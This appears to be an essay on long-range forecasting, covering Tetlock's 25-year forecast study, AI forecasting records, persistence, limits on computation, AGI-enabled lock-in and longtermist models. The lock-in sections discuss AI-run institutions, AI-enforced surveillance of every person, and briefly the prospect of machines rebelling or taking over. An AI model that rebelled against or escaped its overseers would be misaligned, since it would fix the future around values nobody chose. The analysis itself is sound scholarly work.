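The researchers used a statistic called the AUC (area under the curve) to measure how well forecasters distinguished cases where a change occurred from cases where it didn't. For forecasts about nuclear weapons, the AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen forecast about a country that went on to get the bomb was higher than a randomly chosen forecast about a country that didn't, counting a tie as half. Guessing gives 0.5, and ranking every future nuclear power above every other country gives 1.

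| Subject and forecasters | AUC at 5 years | AUC at 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, specialists | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Nuclear weapons, generalists | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Borders, both groups | 0.86 | 0.75 |

The nuclear specialists lost almost none of their advantage over guessing in 25 years. On borders, specialists and generalists both lost about a third of theirs, and specializing in borders made no measurable difference.

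The AUC measures only whether forecasters ranked the countries in the right order. Someone who gave 2% to every country that got the bomb and 1% to every other would score a perfect 1. The researchers also used the Brier score, which squares the gap between the forecast and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't), so lower scores are better. At 25 years the nuclear specialists averaged 0.05 and the generalists 0.08, compared with 0.12 for always predicting no change. At five years, always predicting no change matched the specialists' score because hardly anything had happened yet. On borders, both groups scored 0.15 at 25 years, compared with 0.23 for always predicting no change.

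The forecasts for individual countries show more clearly what the specialists knew. On average, they put the chance of Pakistan, North Korea and India having a bomb within 25 years at between 71% and 75%, while the generalists put it slightly above 50% for all three. The generalists gave higher chances than the specialists to countries that could have built a bomb but had reasons not to, such as Taiwan (7% compared with 1%) and Saudi Arabia (14% compared with 6%). Both groups were about evenly divided on Iran, which had not declared a bomb by 2022.

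Poast suggests that specialists did better on nuclear weapons because a newspaper reader can easily underestimate how hard the weapons are to build. Treisman, another commentator, thinks expertise helps when the causes are regular enough to learn but not obvious to everyone. A country needs certain materials, money and a reason to want the bomb, and specialists can check for each. Borders change for too many different reasons to check in the same way, and few people can be experts on Sudan, Quebec and the Caucasus at once.

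These results are encouraging for forecasting 25 years ahead, but Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge many weaknesses. The samples were tiny. The test of expertise was crude, and in 1988 it was a single true-or-false question about the person's career. Participants had to hurry, spending about a minute on each country. They could choose only multiples of 10%, so anyone who thought a risk was 3% had to answer zero, and 65% of all answers were zero. The researchers chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a reasonable chance, and they concede that they asked easy questions about a calm period of history.

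The nuclear results also depend heavily on three countries. The specialists' record would look quite different if Pakistan had kept its bomb undeclared, or if the North Korean regime had collapsed in the late 1990s. When the researchers rescored everything as if Iran had acquired nuclear weapons, the specialists' advantage grew slightly. Adding Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya reduced the advantage without removing it. But in their reply to the commentators, Tetlock and colleagues accept that a chain reaction of proliferation through the Arab world and beyond would soon have eliminated it.

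They also checked whether people's forecasts for different periods were consistent. If a country has a 10% chance of getting nuclear weapons in each five-year period, it has a 19% chance over ten years and a 41% chance over 25. Most people who gave a chance of 10% or more for the first five years raised their forecasts too little for the longer periods. The nuclear specialists came closest to the right pattern. Someone who misjudges how risk accumulates over 25 years will probably do worse over 300.

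In 1997 the participants also estimated the chance that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat. Their average answers were:

| Within | Specialists | Generalists |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

The last row can't be scored until 2097. The specialists have the better record so far, because they gave lower chances for the first 25 years and nobody used a nuclear weapon. That record doesn't help to choose between the groups' forecasts for the next 75 years, because the specialists gave almost the same answers as everyone else for that period.

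A low forecast also scores well only if the disaster doesn't happen. If a nuclear war had broken out between 1997 and 2007, the specialists would have scored worse than the generalists. Nobody can tell from one run of history whether the specialists judged the risk well or were lucky. Tetlock and colleagues say the true risk could have been 5% a year or a billion times smaller.

### The record on AI

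Long-range forecasts of AI have a poor record. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. Experts contradicted one another, and their predictions resembled those of non-experts and earlier ones that had already failed. The most common prediction was that such AI was 15 to 25 years away. These predictions came from an older generation of forecasters, so they provide little evidence about whether today's forecasters are doing any better.

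A few years later, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) seemed to offer some hope. It acknowledged that nobody can predict individual breakthroughs, but noted that progress in fields such as computer hardware and solar energy had been remarkably regular over long periods. Experts on AI might be able to use similar trends in their forecasts.

Many forecasters have underestimated how fast AI would improve. Sarma and colleagues describe an experiment that the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023, in which forecasters predicted scores on standard AI tests. On MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, the actual score was at the far upper end of what they had thought possible. AI researchers' forecasts had improved by the second year, but the superforecasters still underestimated progress.

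The best evidence comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included superforecasters and experts on AI, climate, nuclear war or pandemics, and the sceptics in the next year's adversarial collaboration came from this group. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them with others of the same type, and then joined mixed teams. They could revise their answers after each stage, and the organisers promised prizes for accuracy.

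By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of its 172 questions were known, and the institute scored them in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Its own summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to what AI systems went on to achieve:

| Achievement | Superforecasters | Experts |
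|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

All four outcomes surprised the superforecasters for much the same reason. Language models improved faster than they expected, and anyone who misjudged that was likely to get all four questions wrong. Multiplying the superforecasters' probabilities as if the outcomes were independent gives about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening, which greatly overstates the mistake.

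The forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology. They expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram by 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to be removing at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually were. So assuming that everything will come sooner than forecasters expect would have failed on the climate questions.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But the average participant was less accurate than two simple methods, one that always predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. The institute thinks this was partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median forecast of the whole group was much more accurate than the average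 participant, but still did not outperform the trend method.

The institute had hoped to use short-term records to decide whose long-term judgement to trust, but accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with people's views on long-term risks. The superforecasters' errors about AI tests give some reason to doubt their low estimates of AI risk, but someone who misjudges how fast AI will improve may still be right about how dangerous it will be. More of the questions will be resolved in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then have affirmed that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

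### From 25 years to 300

Tetlock and colleagues describe two ways to read the 25-year record. Radical sceptics think that small causes send history in directions nobody can foresee, so any apparent skill at long-range forecasting will turn out to be luck. Moderate "meliorists" expect some areas to be predictable, and think some people can learn to find them.

A sceptic can accept every number in the study and still doubt forecasts made centuries ahead. The researchers chose two slow-changing subjects in a quiet period, expertise helped on only one of them, and that success depended on three countries. Changes that are slow over 25 years also add up over 300, which is twelve such periods. If the borders in the study kept changing at the same rate, only about 5% of them would survive that long unchanged. And in 1726 nobody could have asked which countries would have nuclear weapons.

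The meliorists reply that the sceptics' position is more extreme than it sounds, because giving no weight at all to a good record requires certainty that a sudden break has made the past useless as a guide. They can also point out that accuracy falls faster on some questions than on others. The accuracy of specialists on nuclear weapons hardly declined, and Treisman found that the effect of economic development on democracy was easier to forecast over long periods than short ones. Poast adds that prediction is fairly easy at both extremes of time. Most people will follow their usual routine tomorrow, and over an immense period the continents will join up again. Prediction is harder in between, and a forecast of human history three centuries ahead falls in that range.

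Some meliorists might want to extend the measured decline with a curve. Tetlock and colleagues did this for 50 and 100 years, using a formula in which the Brier score starts at zero and rises towards 1:

Brier score after t years = 1 / (1 + (t/α)^(−β))

α and β are fitted to the results so far. On this projection, shortly after 50 years forecasts about borders become no better than assigning 50% to every question, while the nuclear specialists' forecasts are still better than that at 100 years.

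Extending the same kind of curve through the specialists' scores at 5 and 25 years gives about 0.19 at 300 years, still better than the 0.25 for saying 50% to everything. That estimate is unreliable because the curve contains no information about whether there will be countries in 2326, or whether anybody will want nuclear weapons if there are. Beating 50% is also a low standard for rare events, since someone who had said in 1997 that nothing on the list would ever change would have beaten it easily for 25 years.

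The sceptics seem right that a track record of this length can't justify a detailed forecast for 2326, though the meliorists also seem right that it doesn't show such forecasts to be impossible. Tetlock and colleagues propose an adversarial collaboration, like the one on AI risk, in which each side would first predict how large an advantage specialists will have in a new study. That would help with forecasts for the next 25 years. To forecast 300 years ahead, a forecaster has to find something whose causes are likely to keep operating the whole time, and justify that expectation without relying on a track record.

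## What could stay fixed for centuries

The simplest forecast for the year 2326 is that something which exists now will still exist then. To make it, a forecaster doesn't have to foresee any discovery, but does have to judge how likely it is that something will end the feature first. Persistence is the chance that a feature of today's world is still present after a given time. If the yearly chance of its ending is a constant h, its persistence over T years is (1 − h)^T:

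| Yearly chance of ending | Lasts 100 years | Lasts 300 years | Lasts 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 5% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 74% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 97% | 90% |

To be 90% sure that a feature will last 300 years, a forecaster has to put its chance of ending in any given year below about 1 in 2,850. The feature's own history rarely supports such a low figure. A constitution with a 1% chance of ending each year has an 8% chance of lasting 250 years, so one that has lasted that long may only have been lucky. If people had founded 1,000 institutions in 1726 with the same yearly risk, about 49 would still exist. Those 49 would look durable, yet each would have only a 5% chance of lasting another 300 years.

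Dangers from separate causes also add up. Suppose a government faces ten independent dangers, each with a 0.1% chance of destroying it in any year. Together they give it about a 5% chance of lasting 300 years. Removing five raises that chance to only 22%, while removing nine raises it to 74%. Making something last for centuries therefore requires dealing with nearly every danger it faces, and some writers think AI could make this possible.

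### States that nobody can leave

Human extinction would last without anyone working to maintain it. If the last human died in 2100, no people would be left to reverse it, and a forecaster could be almost certain that no human would be alive in 2326. Humans could return only if machines or aliens recreated them, perhaps from preserved DNA.

But extinction would fix little else about the future. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill points out that if AI wiped out humanity, it would probably go on to build a growing civilisation of its own. He thinks that if some other disaster killed all humans but spared most other mammals, another species would more likely than not develop a civilisation in the hundreds of millions of years before the earth becomes uninhabitable. He also gives about a 50% chance that aliens will eventually settle our part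 of the universe.

If each kind of replacement has a 50% chance and the two are independent, our region has a 25% chance of staying empty forever. Someone who thought the replacements would be as good as human civilisation should then value preventing extinction about 75% less than if nobody would ever replace us. MacAskill's probabilities are guesses, and replacement would take so long that it hardly affects a forecast for 2326.

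### A limit on computing power

Physics also rules out some futures. Krauss and Starkman, in *Universal Limits on Computation* (2004), worked out how much computing any civilisation could ever do:

1. The expansion of the universe is accelerating, so distant galaxies will eventually be impossible to reach or hear from. A civilisation can only ever draw on a finite region.
2. It could send out machines to turn matter into radiation and beam the energy home, but the expansion would weaken the radiation on the way. At most about 3.5 × 10^67 joules could arrive.
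3. The accelerating expansion also gives space a tiny minimum temperature. A computer at that temperature has to spend a minimum amount of energy on each bit it processes.
4. Dividing the energy by the cost per bit gives about 1.35 × 10^120 bits for the whole of the future.

If computing power doubles every 18 months, as in one version of Moore's law, it would take about 399 doublings, or about 600 years, to get from one bit to the limit of 10^120 bits. A computer that already processed 10^18 bits a year would reach the limit in about 500 years.

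The result is not very sensitive to errors in the total. If Krauss and Starkman had underestimated it by a factor of a million, the extra capacity would allow only 20 more doublings, or 30 years. The pace matters more, since doubling every two years would stretch the 600 years to about 800. Krauss and Starkman also assume that the universe's expansion will keep accelerating as it would if the energy of empty space stayed constant.

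So we can be fairly confident that computing power will not keep doubling every 18 months until 2700, and the growth will probably stop much sooner. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), the physicist Seth Lloyd called Moore's law "a law of human ingenuity, not of nature" and warned that computer designers might never reach the physical limits. The calculation rules out very little for 2326, which is well within the 600 years.

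### Machines that preserve a set of values

A limit on computing doesn't determine who will govern or what they will want. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI would make it possible to fix these too, because people could use it to build institutions that pursued almost any chosen values for millions, perhaps trillions, of years.

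Lock-in usually means that the world enters a state it is very unlikely to leave for centuries or longer. Finnveden and his co-authors define it more broadly, as an event that greatly reduces uncertainty about how some important feature of the world will turn out in the long run. The world may keep changing afterwards. MacAskill gives the example of the United States or China dominating the world after superintelligence is invented. The winner's system of government might later change dramatically, but which country won could still affect how good the distant future is.

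The argument begins with how an institution could store its founders' values. Writing preserves some of what people believed, but nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a technology they never saw. With AGI, an institution could store an entire mind and consult it about each new case. The mind could be a scanned human brain, or an AI system that had spent a long time learning exactly what the founders meant.

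The institution would then have to keep the stored mind free of errors. It could hold several copies, compare them regularly and correct any digit that differed from the majority. If each copy of a digit has a 1% chance of changing between checks, a majority of three copies will be wrong about once in 3,400 checks, and a majority of five about once in 100,000. This works only if the errors are independent. An earthquake could destroy every copy in one building, so the institution would also spread them around the world.

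The institution would also need staff who carried out the founders' wishes. Human officials have ambitions of their own, but an institution could in principle give every essential job to AI systems that pursued only its goals. Somebody would first have to solve the alignment problem, which is how to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. Finnveden and his co-authors expect this to be easier for a dominant institution than for companies in a race. Human-level systems would be enough, and the institution could use slow, expensive methods because it could ban any competing systems.

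Even well-aligned machines might change their goals as they learned about the world. To prevent this, the institution could start fresh copies of the original mind for each major decision, brief them in different ways and let them vote. It could also use machines that had learned little to supervise those that had learned a lot. If some argument repeatedly led machines to reject the founding values, the institution could stop them from hearing it. In the extreme case, it could halt all progress in philosophy and technology.

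Finally, the institution would have to survive disasters and enemies. If a huge volcanic eruption blocked out the sun, machines could run on nuclear power. The argument assumes that the institution already has unchallenged military and economic power, so it could watch everyone else closely enough to prevent a revolt. It might still fall to an alien civilisation or some unknown physical event, or end when usable energy ran out.

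Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman regard the arguments about storage and defence as solid, and are less sure about alignment and drift. They know of no convincing reason why goals must drift, but can't rule out every cause. They also say their argument is about what people could build. But perhaps almost nobody would want an institution whose goals they could never change.

### Lock-in escape velocity

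MacAskill thinks people may well want such institutions, and describes other ways for values to last. He imagines Stalin copying his own mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with the copies. Future rulers might also live indefinitely, or design citizens who sincerely approved of them, which would make secret police mostly unnecessary. Ordinary believers could edit their own minds so that they never doubted their religion or party.

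The events that have upset governments in the past might also become rarer. Once people had invented everything that can be invented, no new technology would overturn the existing order. A single world power would have no foreign rivals. If no power dominated, but territory became much easier to defend than to attack, each group might keep what it already held. MacAskill thinks this could apply to whole star systems, so how people first divided them might matter for as long as civilisation lasted.

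Rulers would not need all this technology at the start. Suppose a world government can be fairly sure of surviving for 10 years, uses that time to secure the next 20 years, and then uses those 20 to secure the next 40. MacAskill says a government that can keep doing this has reached "lock-in escape velocity".

How long it would last depends on how quickly the danger falls. Here are three possibilities, with invented figures for the risk:

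| Risk of losing power | Chance of lasting 310 years | Chance of lasting forever |
|---|---|---|
| 10% in every decade | 4% | 0% |
| 10% in each period, as the periods double in length | 59% | 0% |
| 10% in the first period, halving with each longer one | 82% | 81% |

In this example, doubling the length of each period is enough to make a government likely to survive for three centuries. To last permanently, it would also need the risk per period to keep falling. If it became careless after a few centuries of safety, it could still collapse.

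MacAskill expects this century to remove about a third of the variance in how good the future might be, mostly through routes other than extinction or an AI takeover. Holden Karnofsky is more cautious about lock-in, though he has relied on it in arguing that this may be the most important century in history. In the Cold Takes post *Weak point in "most important century": lock-in*, he called his own main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy".

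### Rivals, rebels and distance

People have a poor record of building things to last forever. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich", for example, lasted 12 years. But Finnveden and his co-authors argue that past governments fell for reasons that AGI might remove, such as invasion, the death of a leader or a mutinous army. MacAskill compares history to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably before settling in one slot, so past change doesn't show that change will continue.

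These replies show that the past can't rule out lock-in. But a roulette ball settles because friction slows it, and nobody has observed a similar force slowing history. Removing one cause of change may also have little effect while others remain. For example, an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which Finnveden and his co-authors cite, suggests that dictators who never aged would stay in power only about four years longer on average.

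Competition is a more serious problem, because the argument is strongest for an institution that has already defeated its rivals. If several powers remained, those that grew fastest might crowd out the rest, whatever their founders had wanted. Finnveden and his co-authors reply that aligned machines might be equally good at gathering power whatever their goals, so competition would not favour any particular values. But some goals leave less to invest in growth. A society that spent half its income on making people comfortable would grow more slowly than one that reinvested everything, even if their machines were equally capable.

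Competition also makes drift harder to prevent. The surest way to prevent drift in machines is to stop them from learning anything new, but an institution that did so might fall behind its rivals. Even without rivals, it could remain stuck on Earth until the Sun made the planet uninhabitable.

Distance would slow supervision. A settlement 100 light years away would wait 200 years for an answer from Earth. Finnveden and his co-authors suggest sending each settlement a perfect copy of the founding values, with rules for settling disputes if separated groups met again. But if each of 1,000 settlements had an independent 99.9% chance of staying loyal, the chance that all of them would stay loyal is only 37%. The damage a disloyal settlement could do would depend on whether attack or defence was easier.

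Rebellion by people may be the easiest of these problems for the institution to solve. In 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent computer chips that could probably do at least as many calculations per second as a human brain. At that rate, having a human-level machine watch each person around the clock would have cost nearly $88,000 per person a year, far more than the world could afford. But the price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade. The greater danger is that the machines themselves would rebel. The future might then still become fixed, but around values nobody had chosen.

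These arguments justify taking lock-in seriously, but they provide little evidence about how likely it is, and they don't show which values would last. Bostrom proposes predicting those values from the people who build the first superintelligence, which would at least narrow the possibilities but has its own difficulties.

### Tarsney's model

Someone who wants to help people in the far future needs to make a difference that both lasts and matters. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney notes that making a lasting difference is sometimes easy. Anyone who points a laser at the sky can be reasonably confident that some of its light will still be travelling through space a billion years from now, but that light won't make anyone better off.

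Tarsney built a model to find out how long an important difference would have to last. It compares spending $1 million on public health in poor countries with spending it on research to prevent pandemics that could end civilisation. In the version published as *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* (2023), the public health spending produces 10,000 extra years of healthy life.

He estimated the benefit of the research cautiously. He assumed that if all humanity worked on nothing else for a thousand years, it could raise the chance that civilisation survives those years by at least one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labour. On these figures, a million dollars of research raises the chance of survival by p = 2 × 10^−14, or one in 50 trillion.

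After those thousand years, the difference lasts until some event makes it irrelevant. A later disaster might destroy the civilisation that the research had saved. Or, if civilisation had died out, another might have arisen in its place. Tarsney calls the yearly rate of such events r, so a low r means high persistence. If people stay on earth and civilisation produces v years of healthy life annually, the expected benefit of the research is approximately

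p × v / r

If v is 6 billion, the research matches the health programme when r is about 0.000000012, or one nullifying event every 83 million years. Thornley notes in *Summary* that a civilisation confined to earth would probably face greater dangers than that.

If people settle other stars, the research has a much larger expected benefit. The settled region then grows with the cube of time, so dividing r by ten can multiply the expected benefit by about ten thousand. In this case, the research has the higher expected value if r is below about 0.000135 a year, or one event every 7,400 years. Tarsney thought real values of r were quite likely to be lower.

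He chose most of his figures to be unfavourable to the research. If $1 million could reduce the risk by one in ten billion, and a future civilisation on earth produced 100 times as much value as today's, the research would be the better choice for any r below 0.006. Uncertainty about r also favours the research, for the same reason that uncertainty about discount rates favours the lowest rate.

But the largest results depend on very small probabilities. Thornley describes an example in which the research is over 100 billion times as valuable as the health programme. This result depends on the possibility that people settle the stars, r is at most one in a million and each star supports an enormous number of lives. Someone who gives all three together only a one-in-a-trillion chance can still reach it. In a talk about the model, Tarsney called longtermism "mostly robust" to the challenge but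 acknowledged the worry about tiny probabilities, which resembles Pascal's mugging.

The model shows how low r must be, but nobody can check whether the real value is that low. It also assumes that the survival of civilisation is good on average. Tarsney recognises that if someone thinks the far future is about as likely to be terrible as wonderful, the expected value of v could be close to zero, in which case even perfect persistence would be worth very little.

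### Which direction is better?

The philosopher G. E. Moore wrote in 1903 that no rational person would rely on "any forecast that went beyond a few centuries at most". James Lenman developed a related worry in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000). Cluelessness means having no adequate ground for saying whether an act has better or worse total consequences than its alternatives.

Lenman imagines a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman who turns out to be an ancestor of Hitler. Ordinary acts can have similarly large effects, because a short delay can change who meets whom and which children are born, and those children affect everyone after them. People can therefore foresee only a tiny part of an act's consequences.

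In *Cluelessness* (2016), Hilary Greaves gave the best reply. She argued that in cases like the bandit's, the unforeseeable effects cancel out in expectation. The bandit had no more reason to expect a tyrant if he spared the woman than if he killed her. Suppose that sparing her brings a foreseeable benefit of 1, and equal chances of a further gain or loss of a million. The expected benefit is still 1. Lenman doubted that ignorance alone could justify treating the chances as equal, but the reply is convincing where every reason to expect a gain has a matching reason to expect a loss.

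Greaves thought other cases were harder, because the reasons on each side are different and nobody knows how to weigh them. A law that slowed AI research in one country might give its scientists time to make the technology safe, or it might let a less careful country take the lead. If the leading country's values then lasted for centuries, the law's effects could be enormously good or bad.

We can't assume that such effects cancel exactly. If they did, a small extra benefit should settle the matter, but few people would support the law just because it also saved $1,000. One reply is that people have to choose anyway, and a rough estimate is better than none. Tarsney takes this approach, since his model gives every possibility a precise probability. But two careful people could reach opposite estimates without either making a mistake. It is safer to look for actions that have good results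 on all the reasonable estimates, though there may not be many.

### How many choices does the far future decide?

In *The Scope of Longtermism*, the philosopher David Thorstad suspects that the long-term effects of a choice outweigh the short-term ones less often than many longtermists believe. He gives three reasons: the chance of making a large difference may shrink quickly with time, possible benefits and harms may nearly cancel out, and people may never think of the actions that would help most.

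To see how the first reason works, suppose the value at stake doubles every century but the chance of affecting it falls by three quarters. Each century then adds half as much expected value as the one before, and all later centuries together add only as much as the first. If the chance falls by only one quarter, each century adds 50% more than the last, and most of the expected value lies in the distant future.

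MacAskill's case for lock-in is the best reply to this part of Thorstad's argument. If AI fixes an important feature of the world, the chance of affecting it may stop shrinking. Thorstad also allows for exceptions, such as searching for dangerous asteroids, which astronomers can track and whose effects in a collision they know. Even if such choices are rare, a government or a large donor can look for them. But most decisions don't offer such an opportunity, and affecting which values become permanent would help only if we could tell which were better.

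### Consequences nobody has thought of

Anthony DiGiovanni raises the most sweeping objection in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (2025). An impartial altruist wants to choose whatever is best for everyone, including people in the distant future. DiGiovanni argues that this requires judging consequences nobody has conceived of, and that we have no good reason to give those consequences precise values.

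Suppose a proposed AI treaty has foreseeable benefits worth 10, but its unforeseen effects could reasonably have an expected value anywhere from −50 to +60. The total lies between −40 and +70. Since this range includes zero, the altruist can't say whether the treaty is better than doing nothing, and adding 1 to its benefits wouldn't change that.

The argument applies equally to feeding a hungry child, which also has consequences centuries later. It therefore doesn't favour short-term projects over long-term ones, at least for someone who compares everything impartially. People may still have other reasons to feed the child, such as a duty to relieve suffering they can see.

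One way to resist DiGiovanni's conclusion is to narrow the range. If previous treaties have usually had mild side effects, −50 may be too pessimistic. This argument helps more with the next few decades than with the next few centuries, because nobody has observed the side effects of an AI treaty over 300 years.

People who can't yet tell which future is best should try to keep several possible, so that later people who know more can choose. Sceptics can object that we don't know how later people would use that freedom, so preserving it might make things worse. That's fair, but people who can change course can at least correct some of their mistakes.

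Keeping the future open might require lasting institutions. If one group could seize permanent control at any time, a promise to let later generations decide would offer little protection. Finnveden and his co-authors suggest that people might build institutions that resist all changes except those made through processes the founders approve of, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. These institutions would need some of the same safeguards as a permanent dictatorship, and the founders would still have to decide who could vote.
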